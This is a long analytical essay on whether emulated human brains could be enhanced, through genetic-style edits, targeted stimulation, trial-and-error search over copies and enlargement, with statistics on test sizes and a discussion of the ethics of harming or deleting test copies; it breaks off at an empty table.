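Geneticists have improved memory in living animals without understanding the whole brain. The best-known case involves the NMDA receptor, which opens when one neuron releases glutamate while the neuron receiving it is already excited. The open receptor lets in calcium, which starts the reactions that strengthen the synapse between them. Neuroscientists call this lasting strengthening long-term potentiation. Receptors that contain a component called NR2B stay open longer, but brains make less NR2B as they mature.

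In 1999 Joe Tsien's group reported on mice that they had engineered to make extra NR2B in the forebrain. The team called them Doogie mice, after a teenage doctor in an American television series. Flinn (2016), in *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory*, describes how they did on several tests:

- **Recognising objects:** Mice prefer to sniff things they haven't met before. The Doogie mice still treated a familiar object as familiar up to three days later, by which time ordinary mice had forgotten it.
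- **Remembering danger:** After a shock, the Doogie mice froze more than ordinary mice when they returned to the same cage or heard the same tone, even ten days later. They also stopped freezing sooner once the cage or tone had repeatedly come without a shock.
- **Finding a hidden platform in a pool:** The Doogie mice were faster in the third and fourth sessions, but the ordinary mice then caught up.

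This simple parameter change, limited to one part of the brain, improved several kinds of memory in mice. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation*, made the same change in rats, which also remembered better.

A second experiment by the same group makes the gain look smaller. The researchers gave some of the mice three hours a day in a large box with toys, tunnels and a wheel. After two weeks, ordinary mice that had used the box did as well as the Doogie mice on the tests of fear memory, and their NR2B had risen by 250 per cent. The box did not improve the Doogie mice's results on those tests. On the harder object test, ordinary mice that had used the box matched Doogie mice kept in bare cages, but Doogie mice that had used the box did better than both.

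Part of the genetic enhancement may therefore have compensated for the dullness of a laboratory cage. The object test suggests that extra NR2B can also help animals that already live in stimulating surroundings, which is the more relevant comparison for an emulation of an educated adult. Nobody has measured that gain in people.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, found that the change also made Doogie mice react more strongly than other mice to injections that cause inflammation, though they reacted normally to brief pain. Bostrom and colleagues cited these mice as a warning about hidden side effects. The extra NR2B had strengthened signals in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insular cortex, two regions involved in pain, as well as in regions that store memories.

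A local edit might avoid this problem. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that blocking NR2B receptors in the anterior cingulate reduced oversensitivity to touch after inflammation. An editor could perhaps add NR2B to an emulation's hippocampus, the region most important for forming new memories of events, and leave the pain regions alone. The case for precise editing is stronger here than for simulated Adderall, because the useful and harmful effects seem to come partly from different brain regions. However, Doogie mice also have better working memory, which relies more on the cortex, so an edit confined to the hippocampus might lose that benefit.

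*Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) lists 47 kinds of mutant mouse with improved memory. Some of the mutations increase excitation, others reduce inhibition, and many alter the chemistry that turns a brief signal into a lasting change. The list includes only successes, and Lee notes that altering a gene in the brain usually makes memory worse.

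Lee's review can also be used to test how well a plausible theory of memory guides design. If long-term potentiation is how the brain stores memories, strengthening it should improve memory. Researchers had measured potentiation in 38 of the 47 mutants and found it stronger in 36. But Lee lists 13 other mutants in which potentiation was stronger and memory didn't improve. Twelve of them did worse on at least one memory test. One mutant, which lacked the protein PSD-95, had much stronger potentiation but severe problems with spatial learning. An engineer who aimed only for stronger potentiation would therefore have improved memory in some mice and badly impaired it in others.

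Several of the improvements also made memories harder to revise. Mice with extra AC1, an enzyme involved in strengthening synapses, recognised objects better but were slower to lose a fear after the threat had gone. Mice without the protein FKBP12 remembered a dangerous place better, but they struggled to find a platform in a pool after it was moved, and they buried marbles more repetitively than normal mice. A person with a similar change might remember more but find it harder to change their mind.

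Doogie mice lost their fears faster, so better memory doesn't always have this drawback. But Lee warns that other enhanced mutants may have problems that nobody has tested for. Most laboratories check whether a mouse can find a platform or remember a shock, but few also test the same animal for pain, anxiety, social behaviour and flexibility.

### Stimulating chosen cells in living brains

Genes affect neurons in large groups, but an electrode can stimulate just one. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to lick when they felt a weak electrical current in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. When the researchers then stimulated a single neuron there, the rats licked slightly more often than without stimulation, so one neuron among millions can influence what an animal does. The experiment didn't make the rats more capable, and they had trained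 for a long time to notice this sort of signal.

Stimulation has improved memory in some people. The method most relevant to emulations comes from Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and their colleagues. While a memory forms, a part of the hippocampus called CA3 sends signals to a neighbouring part called CA1. The team records neurons in both and fits a mathematical model that predicts CA1's firing from CA3's, using trials that the person later remembered correctly. Electrodes then stimulate CA1 in the pattern it should produce when memory is working well.

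They first used this method to restore a lost ability. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, rats with a damaged connection between CA3 and CA1 succeeded on fewer than half of the trials in a memory task, but on more than 90 per cent when the device was switched on.

In 2018 Hampson and colleagues reported a test on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The patients scored about 35 per cent higher on picture-memory tasks with stimulation than without it. The pattern of stimulation seems to matter, because *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that patterns from a patient's own model worked significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency.

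A different 2018 trial, by Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues, stimulated the side of the temporal lobe rather than the hippocampus. Software learned to recognise brain activity that usually came before a patient forgot a word, and triggered a pulse only then. In 25 epilepsy patients this raised the chance of recalling a word by 15 per cent in relative terms, so someone who would normally remember 30 words out of 100 would remember about 34 or 35. An earlier study by Joshua Jacobs and colleagues had found that stimulating the hippocampal region without such timing made memory worse. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* likewise reports that timing and exact placement appear critical.

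A later trial, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, applied the method to people with past head injuries. Another, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), tried to help patients remember particular features or categories of image. Stimulation changed performance in only some cases, and sometimes for the worse. *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current memory devices "still largely exploratory".

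These percentages look larger than the effects of stimulants, but we can't convert them into a standardised mean difference without knowing how much scores varied. The trials were small, and their patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory. Some of the gain probably came from correcting a problem that healthy people don't have.

The hippocampal method gets around part of the knowledge problem. It worked even though its designers knew only which firing patterns came before success, not what the patterns meant. An operator could use the same idea much more widely on an emulation, for instance by recording the whole brain during thousands of good and bad attempts at a problem and then nudging it towards the patterns that came before the good ones.

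But the target always comes from something the person can already do. If a patient remembers 60 per cent of pictures because their hippocampus works well on 60 per cent of trials, copying the good trials could take them towards 100 per cent. It couldn't give them a skill they had never shown. The gain would still be large for most people, because their performance varies a lot from one attempt to the next.

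### Edits to a simulated fly

A model of a brain allows cleaner experiments than an electrode does. Shiu and colleagues simulated the taste of sugar in their fly model, silenced each of the 200 most responsive neurons in turn, and measured the firing of a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis. They counted a neuron as necessary if silencing it reduced that firing by at least 20 per cent. In the model, 47 neurons responded to sugar and could trigger the movement by themselves, but only 14 of these were necessary. Other neurons could compensate for the loss of any one of the rest, at least when the taste was strong.

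Predictions about silencing were fairly good. For the taste of water, the team tested 11 types of neuron in living flies. The model was right about five of the six types it had predicted were necessary and four of the five it had predicted were not. For sugar, the team compared the model's predictions with earlier experiments on ten types. Those experiments had found five types necessary, and the model identified only three of them by the 20 per cent rule.

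The model's overall accuracy of 91 per cent slightly overstates its predictive ability. Many of the 164 predictions came from the experiment in which the team activated 106 types of neuron, and most types had no effect. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92 of the 106 (87 per cent), while the model was right for 101 (95 per cent). The model was 84 per cent accurate on the remaining predictions. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but an editor who made ten changes to a person's emulated brain and was wrong about one or two of them could do that person serious harm.

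The model also made errors that matter for enhancement. Every neuron in it is silent until something activates it. In a living fly, one neuron can release a movement by turning off a second neuron that was suppressing that movement. The model can't reproduce this unless something has already activated the second neuron. Several of the successful mouse mutations worked by reducing inhibition, so a designer who relied on this sort of model could miss some of the most promising edits.

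The experiment closest to an enhancement involved grooming. One group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connects directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, yet barely activates it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons appeared to block the signal, and silencing them let it through. Nobody had tested this in a living fly when the team published the result. A fly with the edit might respond to touches it would normally ignore, but would probably also spend more time grooming and less time eating.

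None of these experiments aimed to make the fly better at anything, and Shiu and colleagues report no edit that did. They used edits to find out what neurons do. Their model predicted that some taste neurons that researchers had associated with attraction would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. Another group used the model to find neurons that regulate walking when a fly tastes sugar. Other researchers train networks with a fly's wiring to do a visual task, adjusting several hundred parameters until the networks succeed. This improves the networks' performance, but the purpose is to match the fly's brain rather than surpass it.

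### Attached calculators, faster recall and better judgement

People have been proposing specific additions for decades. Strout's *Brain Enhancements* (1994) lists extra senses, a larger working memory, a mental calculator or database, and modules for speaking foreign languages. Strout assumes "a good understanding of our neural circuitry", but some of the proposals require much less understanding than others.

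| Edit | What the designer has to know | How to tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Attached calculator | How to pass numbers in and answers out | Check the answers |
| Faster recall of names | Which connections link faces to names, and what else uses them | Time correct answers and count mistakes |
| Larger working memory | How several regions hold, update and use information together | Test many kinds of difficult task |
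| Better judgement | How knowledge, emotion, attention and goals combine in a decision | Follow decisions for years |

A calculator is easiest to add because engineers already know how to build one and could leave nearly all of the brain unchanged. They would only have to understand the connection, which could be fairly crude because brains can learn to use unfamiliar signals. People with cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses in the ear, learn to understand speech from a much poorer signal than a healthy ear provides. An emulated mind could similarly practise until it could send a sum to the calculator and recognise the reply. Hanson argued in his 1994 article that evolution works in a similar way, mostly leaving old brain systems alone and adding new functions by wrapping modules around them.

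The gain might be small, though. Suppose a sum takes a minute by hand, six seconds on an ordinary calculator and one second on a calculator attached to the brain. Someone who does 20 sums a day would save 18 minutes with the ordinary calculator and another 100 seconds with the attached one. An emulation could have an ordinary calculator in its simulated surroundings without any editing. An attached database would have the same limitation, because looking up a fact is different from having it come to mind when it is relevant. A chemist who had learned every known reaction might notice a connection she would never have thought to search for. To give her that ability, a designer would have to join the facts to her existing memories, which would again require understanding her synapses.

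Speeding up recall also requires that understanding, but only for one ability. A name is right or wrong, so a designer can quickly check whether an edit helped. The obvious method would be to strengthen the connections from faces to names, but this can also produce confident mistakes, as the example of Anna, Beth and Clara shows. The designer would therefore have to test for false memories as well as speed.

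Working memory is harder to expand because other parts of the brain have developed to work within its usual limits. Someone who could hold 14 items in mind instead of seven would also need to compare them and ignore the irrelevant ones. A designer who expanded only the storage might produce a person who could repeat longer lists but reasoned no better.

Judgement is the hardest of these to improve by design because no separate part of the brain handles it, and there is no known set of neurons to strengthen. A manager choosing whom to hire uses memories of previous employees, reads the candidate's behaviour, imagines how they would fit in and decides how much risk to take. A fault in any of these steps, or giving one too much weight, could lead to a bad choice.

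It would also be hard to tell whether an edit had worked. Suppose it raised the manager's share of good hires from 70 to 75 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with an ordinary statistical test, researchers would need to compare about 1,300 hires by the edited manager with 1,300 by the original. At ten hires a year each, that would take about 130 years. Copies of the manager could share the work, and a designer with no theory of judgement could test edits on them by trial and error. But it might still take a year or more to see how each hire turned out, and people would have to agree on which hires were good.

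## Searching for improvements by testing copies

An operator who doesn't know which edit would improve a manager's judgement could still try thousands of edits on copies of the manager and keep the copy that hires best. Evolution produced the human brain by a similar process that required no understanding, and farmers bred better wheat and faster horses long before anyone knew about genes. An emulation would suit this method unusually well because every trial could begin from the same saved state. An edited copy and an unedited one would start the test with identical memories, skills and moods.

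*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes two kinds of experiment. In the first, thousands or millions of copies of one person learn by different methods. The experimenters test them all, start the next "generation" from the best performers, and delete the rest to free computing power. This is a search for better teaching methods that doesn't change the brain's design. In the second, the experimenters alter the emulation to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but thinks a few might make them more productive.

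Repeating the second experiment many times would make it an evolutionary algorithm. The software would give each copy a few random edits, test all the copies, combine the edits of the best ones, add some new edits and start again. Engineers already use such algorithms to design simpler things, such as a satellite antenna that NASA launched in 2006. Combining local edits would work only between copies of the same person, because most synapses in one brain have no exact counterpart in another.

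Developers might use trial and error even if they weren't trying to improve the mind. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* quotes Hanson's expectation that they would try many ways to run an emulation more efficiently, "checking to see that their bot stayed sane". He expected them to make it hundreds or thousands of times more efficient before further gains became hard to find. These changes would be easier to test than attempts at a better mind, which have no existing model to match, because developers could compare each version with the original and treat any important difference as a mistake.

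### Would random changes break a brain?

Hanson is less hopeful about improving the mind itself. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), a post to a mailing list, he compares the brain to "spaghetti object code", meaning a tangled program that exists only as raw machine instructions. He objects to blind search because brains are fragile. Random changes would nearly always do harm, and nobody would understand brains well enough to choose better changes. He still expects some small successes, and in *The Age of Em* he assumes that 1,000 "useful mind tweaks" will eventually be available.

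People who think a search could achieve more point out how much damage brains survive. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of the brain, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child, and many of these children go on to talk, walk and attend school. Hanson himself argued in 1994 that emulation should be possible because brain states withstand small disturbances. But in the same article he expected that emulations with slight faults, for example in how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

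*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while small chemical changes can alter memory, emotion and personality. Sedatives such as Valium, for instance, make it harder to form new memories. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses would remain recognisable but drift away from the original person, as someone might after years on a drug. If so, a copy would probably survive most small local edits, but changes to its parameters would be riskier.

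A brain can also survive a change without benefiting from it. Children who lose half their brain usually have a weak hand and can't see half of their visual field, and their recovery takes months or years of relearning. Brains evolved under selection pressure to withstand injury and ageing, but not to withstand a sudden doubling of the connections between two regions.

A model that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 helps explain why small changes are more promising than large ones. Imagine a brain's design as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each feature that can vary, and the best design as another point at distance z. A random edit moves the design a distance r in a random direction. The chance that this brings it closer to the best design is roughly

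chance of improvement = 1 − Φ(r√n ÷ 2z)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With 100 dimensions, an edit that covers 2 per cent of the distance helps 46 per cent of the time. One that covers 20 per cent helps 16 per cent of the time, and one that covers 60 per cent helps only about 0.1 per cent of the time. A brain has far more than 100 features, which makes large random edits even less likely to help. The model leaves out a lot, including edits that have no effect, but it suggests that a search should make small changes. The difficulty is that small changes bring small benefits, which are hard to detect.

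### How many copies a test needs

Suppose an edit raises a score by d = 0.2, about as much as a stimulant. To detect this, experimenters would compare a group of edited copies with a group of unedited ones. The number they need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For d = 0.2, n is about 393.

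That figure assumes that copies vary as much as people do. Copies of one saved state should vary much less, because they have the same genes, education and memories. Their scores would still differ because of noise in their simulated neurons and luck with the questions. If the scores spread 0.3 times as widely as people's, the number falls to 393 × 0.3², or about 35. Nobody has measured the real ratio, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The spread could be zero if the simulation contained no randomness and every copy answered the same questions. But every copy would then repeat the same run, so the experimenters would have to vary the questions and the noise to find out whether the edit helped in general.

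Testing many edits also produces false positives. If experimenters screen 10,000 useless edits at the 5 per cent level, about 500 will appear to have an effect by chance, and half of those will look like improvements. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with about 4.56, and each group then needs about 1,460 copies. The table shows how many copy-years (one copy running for one year) it would take to screen all 10,000 edits if each copy runs for six months, long enough to reveal some of the slower side effects.

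| Standard of evidence | If copies vary as much as people | If copies vary 0.3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent for each edit | 393 per group, 3.9 million copy-years | 35 per group, 350,000 copy-years |
| Corrected for 10,000 edits | 1,460 per group, 15 million copy-years | 131 per group, 1.3 million copy-years |

These searches would be impossible on present hardware. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation running at normal speed would occupy about 20,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, and cost about $40,000 an hour. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 such emulations, which would take more than 7,000 years to complete the largest search in the table, at a cost of about $5 quadrillion. Computing would have to become a million times cheaper to bring that cost down to $5 billion.

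Testing in two rounds would reduce the copy-years needed. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 edits work, the rest do nothing, and copies vary 0.3 times as much as people. A first round with 35 copies per group would pick out about 80 of the working edits and 248 useless ones. Retesting those 328 with fresh copies would leave about 64 working edits and 6 useless ones. The two rounds would take about 360,000 copy-years instead of 1.3 million, but would miss about 36 edits that work.

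The second round is also necessary because the edits that do best in the first would look better than they are. Even if all 10,000 edits were useless, the best would appear, by chance, to raise scores by about 0.28 standard deviations in groups of 35, which is more than most trials have found for stimulants.

Results from copies of one saved state apply only to that mind. Suppose an edit raises scores by 0.2 on average, but its effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 31 per cent of people would then score lower with the edit. Even if copies cost nothing, experimenters would need emulations of about 32 different people to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the average effect was above zero. Scanning more people might then be the main expense.

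A company might not care whether an edit worked on anyone else. Hanson expects copies of only about 1,000 people to earn most of the wages in his imagined economy, so a separate search for each of them could be profitable. Shulman expects some improvements to depend on the peculiarities of one mind. The more improvements are like this, the greater the advantage for a group of copies that keeps experimenting on itself.

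### When small gains add up

If a search found twenty edits that each gave a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, and the gains added up, the total would be 4. About one person in 30,000 scores that far above average on an IQ test. The gains would add up if each edit removed a different obstacle and worked equally well with or without the others.

Genetics gives some reason to think that many small changes to a brain could add up to a large improvement. Geneticists can predict much of the variation in people's height by adding up thousands of small effects, and breeders have used such effects to move animals far outside their original range. Given the same feed, meat chickens bred in 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a breed from 1957. But fast-growing chickens are also prone to leg and heart problems. Breeders also started with useful genetic variation, while an engineer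 editing a brain would first have to find the useful edits.

Edits could also interfere with each other. Two edits that each raise dopamine's effect to its best level could together overshoot that level, as a double dose of a stimulant would, and the whole gain would disappear.

Interactions can do serious damage even when each is tiny. Twenty edits form 190 pairs. If each pair lowers the score by an average of 0.01, the total gain is

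20 × 0.2 − 190 × 0.01 = 2.1 standard deviations

If each pair of edits lowers the total by 0.02, only 0.2 remains, so all twenty edits together are worth no more than one edit alone. These interactions would be hard to detect by testing pairs. Even with the smaller spread between copies, detecting an interaction of 0.02 would take about 7,000 copies in each of four groups (neither edit, the first, the second, and both).

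A safer method is to add one edit at a time to a copy of the best mind so far and test the result. An edit that combines badly with earlier ones would then fail its test. Twenty rounds of six months would take ten years of the copies' time, though a faster computer could shorten the wait for everyone else. This method would miss changes that help only in combination, like the packages Yudkowsky proposed. An evolutionary algorithm could find some of them if it kept a varied population that included a few poor performers. But twenty edits have more than a million possible combinations, so it could test only a small share of them.

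### Better scores without better thinking

A search selects whatever raises the score. Some edits will make a copy think better, while others will make it guess more cleverly on multiple-choice questions or give answers without checking them. Suppose each edit has two independent effects, one on general ability and one that matters only in this test, and the second varies twice as much from edit to edit. Among the edits with the highest scores, the average share of the gain that comes from ability is

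1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 20 per cent

A selected mind that scored one standard deviation higher on the test would then be only about 0.2 standard deviations more able. Selection could also change a mind's values, because one way to score higher is to care about little except the test.

If the experimenters use the same questions for a hundred generations, they will select edits that suit those questions, even if each copy restarts from a saved state and can't remember them. They would need to keep some tests out of the selection process and use them only to check the results.

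Better still, the experimenters could give the copies long and varied jobs like the ones they will eventually do. But some results, such as how a manager's new employees turn out, arrive slowly however fast the computer runs. The experimenters could speed this up by simulating the employees, but the employees would have to be emulated people too, which would add to the cost and to the number of minds in the experiment. A search will therefore be much better at improving arithmetic or memory for words than at improving judgement.

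### What the failed copies might go through

In the largest search in the table, edited copies would live for a total of about 7 million years. If half the edits caused harm, damaged minds would live about half of those years. Experimenters could avoid most of this harm by first running one copy with each edit for one day. These trials would add up to 10,000 days of life, or about 27 years. They would reveal edits that caused immediate seizures or terror, but not a depression that took weeks to develop.

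Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that develops an emulation called Emma by trial and error. Engineers build her from averages of thousands of brain scans and keep adjusting her connections. Her mind goes through the equivalent of several million years of processing before it works even as well as a dreaming or psychotic person's, and about another million before she is coherent. The company then tests whether she is safe, and erases her memory and adjusts her again whenever she makes a choice it dislikes.

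Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story, including deception and brainwashing. They don't offer it as a prediction or think it is impossible to treat emulations ethically. A search that began with a working emulation of one person would avoid Emma's long incoherent stage, which came from averaging so many brains, but a bad edit could still put a copy into a similar state. Bradley and Saad argue that suffering includes confusion and mental impairment as well as pain, so a copy could suffer badly even if no experimenter meant to hurt it.

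In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the Oxford report on emulation, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes his advice to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system". If a real mouse would suffer in an experiment, researchers should therefore treat the emulated mouse as if it might suffer too. By the same reasoning, they should treat a damaged copy of a person like a patient with a brain injury. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* also quotes Sandberg as saying that pinching a simulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one.

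Gizmodo reports two reasons to worry about the first conscious machines: they would experience their own defects, and nobody would represent them on an ethics committee. It also reports Sandberg's suggestion that researchers give virtual mice virtual painkillers. An operator could similarly reduce activity in the circuits that produce distress in human copies. But distress is one of the clearest signs that an edit has gone wrong, so removing it could hide the failures the experiment was meant to find.

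### Deletion and consent

Shulman considers deletion essential because a failed copy takes up computing power that a new trial could use. But an operator could free that computing power by pausing the copy and storing it, and might be able to repair it later. The 2026 memo estimates that the state of an emulation's synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the largest search would produce 29 million copies, so operators would probably have to store only how each one differed from the original.

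Whether deleting a copy is killing depends partly on what survives. Hanson expects ems to see a copy that ends after a short task as a part of their life they choose not to remember. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he adds that "when life is cheap, death can be cheap as well", because erasing one of many copies loses much less than erasing the last one.

Shulman connects this view to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and personality. On some views of this kind, deleting a copy and replacing it with one saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, just over a third thought a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person would die.

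Comparing deletion to a forgotten party is reasonable for a copy that has run for an hour. A test copy that has run for six months has its own experiences, and if the edit changed how it thinks, no surviving copy is quite like it. So even people who accept Hanson's view of short-lived copies could regard deleting the failed copies as killing. Bradley and Saad take the common-sense view that destroying a person usually wrongs them. They consider the defence that deletion spares a suffering copy something worse, but point out that this wouldn't excuse a company for causing the suffering.

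People could agree to the experiment before their copies separated, so both copies would remember volunteering. *Simulated Ethics and Brainmodding* (2012) proposes that volunteers "bifurcate", with one copy receiving the change and the other serving as the control. The post doesn't settle what should happen afterwards. Both copies might want to carry on separately, or the unchanged copy might want to merge with the other if it had improved, and it isn't clear whether merging would be a kind of death.

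This is much better than copying someone who never agreed, but unlike in an ordinary medical trial, the person who consents may never experience the harm. Patients can usually leave a trial, so an edited copy should be able to leave too, and an operator couldn't then delete it just because the volunteer had once agreed. Some edits could make a copy too confused to ask to leave, so volunteers could specify in advance when an operator must stop, for instance after an hour of severe distress, and whether to repair, store or delete the copy.

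Shulman thinks experimenters would choose people willing to have their copies deleted, and might then use further experiments to strengthen that willingness. He compares such people to a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Bradley and Saad object to a company producing consent by manipulating the mind that gives it. Their objection seems right, since an edit that made copies agree to anything would remove the protection that consent is supposed to provide. Choosing people who were already willing before they were scanned would be more defensible.

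Safeguards would also make a search slower and more expensive. Shulman warns that a country with strict rules could fall behind one without them and then abandon its rules. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Sandberg as saying "we don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses". Avoiding that could require international agreement on how to treat test copies.

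### If emulations feel nothing

Testing and deleting copies would be a much smaller moral problem if emulations weren't conscious. Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib that Hanson tacitly assumes throughout his analysis that "ems are just as human as you or me". In a well-known argument against that assumption, the philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. If consciousness is a physical product of living neurons, as rain is of clouds, a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious. Deleting a failed copy would then be no worse than deleting a failed draft, except perhaps for its effect on the people who did it.

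The usual reply is that simulating some things does produce them. A simulated calculator really adds numbers, because addition depends only on following the right steps. Nobody knows whether consciousness is more like addition or like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. Asking the copies wouldn't help, because an accurate emulation would describe its feelings just as the original person would, whether or not it had any.

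Bradley and Saad think an emulation deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. Even a small chance matters when a search uses so many copies. If the chance were 1 per cent, the search that took 15 million copy-years would involve an expected 150,000 years of conscious experience, or about 2,000 human lifetimes.

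## Enlarging an emulated brain

Simulated drugs, edits and searches leave a person with roughly the neurons they had when they were scanned, while enlargement adds more. Food and childbirth would no longer limit brain size, but enlargement has the least direct evidence of these changes, because no surgeon can add a tenth to someone's cortex and observe the effect. Researchers rely instead on data from people who grew up with bigger brains, neuron counts from other species, and a few animal experiments.

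### Connecting new neurons

A programmer can easily create a neuron in software by reusing the equations for an existing type, but connecting it to the rest of the brain is hard. A neuron with no inputs usually stays silent, and one with no outputs can't affect other neurons even when it fires. Adding a million unconnected neurons would therefore increase the cost of the simulation without changing how the rest of the brain behaves.

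Badly connected neurons could be worse than useless. Suppose each spike (one firing of a neuron) triggers 0.9 further spikes on average. One extra spike then leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 spikes

before the activity dies out. If new excitatory neurons raise that 0.9 by 10 per cent, to 0.99, the total becomes 100 spikes. If they raise it by 12 per cent, each spike triggers slightly more than one other, and activity grows until something stops it, as in a seizure. An engineer would therefore have to add inhibitory neurons too (they make up about a fifth of the cortex) or weaken the existing connections.

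A safer way to begin is to copy neurons that already work. Suppose a neuron sends a signal of strength 0.4 to its neighbour. The engineer replaces the neuron with two copies that receive the same inputs and each send a signal of 0.2. The neighbour still receives 0.4, so the person should behave as before. Programmers already enlarge artificial neural networks this way. If the copies have independent noise, their combined signal is also about 29 per cent less noisy than the original's.

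Doubling a whole brain like this would double both the number of neurons and the number of inputs to each one, so the number of connections would rise fourfold. The emulation could then need about four times as much computation to run. An engineer could reduce this by removing half of each neuron's inputs and strengthening the rest, but the emulation would then match the original less exactly.

Apart from the lower noise, the person would gain nothing at first. Two neurons that always do the same thing can't store more than one neuron can. They can store more only as learning makes them different, perhaps with one responding to Anna's face and the other to Beth's. The engineer would have to give them small random differences to start with, and the person would need new experiences to learn from. Nobody knows how long this would take, but someone with twice as much cortex might need years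 of study to benefit from it.

### Do people with bigger brains think better?

People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests, on average. The first study to measure brain volume with MRI scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 with IQ in 40 students, but larger studies have found much weaker links. An early meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig's group, *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015), combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. At that correlation, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points, above average.

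That figure may be slightly too high. In the same data, the correlation was 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) analyzed data from more than three times as many people and again got 0.24. They also recalculated the average under hundreds of reasonable combinations of methods and samples. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26.

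Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) registered their method for *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* before analysing the data, to avoid publication bias. They used scans of 13,608 British adults over 40 and adjusted for sex, age, height and ancestry. Brain volume had a correlation of 0.19 with scores on a two-minute reasoning test and explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in them. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points. Such a short test is unreliable, and correcting for that raises the correlation to as much as 0.25.

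Gignac and Bates argue in *Brain Volume and Intelligence* that the best estimate is higher still, at about 0.40, because studies with longer and more varied tests find stronger correlations. Their point about measurement is fair, but their analysis used only about a fifth of the samples then available. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes a later analysis of 18,426 people from the same British project, which found a correlation of 0.28. The true correlation is probably between 0.2 and 0.3.

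Bigger brains may not cause the higher scores, since something else, such as good childhood nutrition, could increase both. Comparing siblings removes many such differences between families. Early sibling studies with fewer than 100 people found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher, but *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used a larger sample and did find one.

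Genes provide another test of whether brain size affects intelligence. If it does, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores, but variants that raise scores in some other way, such as by improving synapses, needn't affect size. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction, while only 151 of the 243 variants (62 per cent) most clearly linked to intelligence affected brain volume in the same direction. The pattern weakened when later studies added more variants. Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but that volume may only stand in for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

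Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, tried to measure the effect using Mendelian randomisation, which treats the genetic variants a person happens to inherit as a natural experiment. They estimated that one standard deviation of extra volume inside the skull raises cognitive ability by 0.22 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.33. But they also found evidence that higher ability enlarges the brain. Some variants may affect both directly, which would bias both estimates. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* also reports that larger brains raise ability, but its estimates differed between variants by much more than chance would explain.

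### What doubling the brain might add

An average brain in the British sample has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, including fluid, and the results imply a standard deviation of about 146. Doubling the volume would therefore add about 10 standard deviations. If each of these added 0.24 standard deviations of intelligence, the gain would be

10 × 0.24 × 15 = 36 IQ points

This would raise an average person's IQ to 136, which fewer than one person in 100 reaches. The same calculation with other estimates gives a wide range of results.

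| Source of the estimate | Gain per standard deviation of volume | IQ points from doubling |
|---|---|---|
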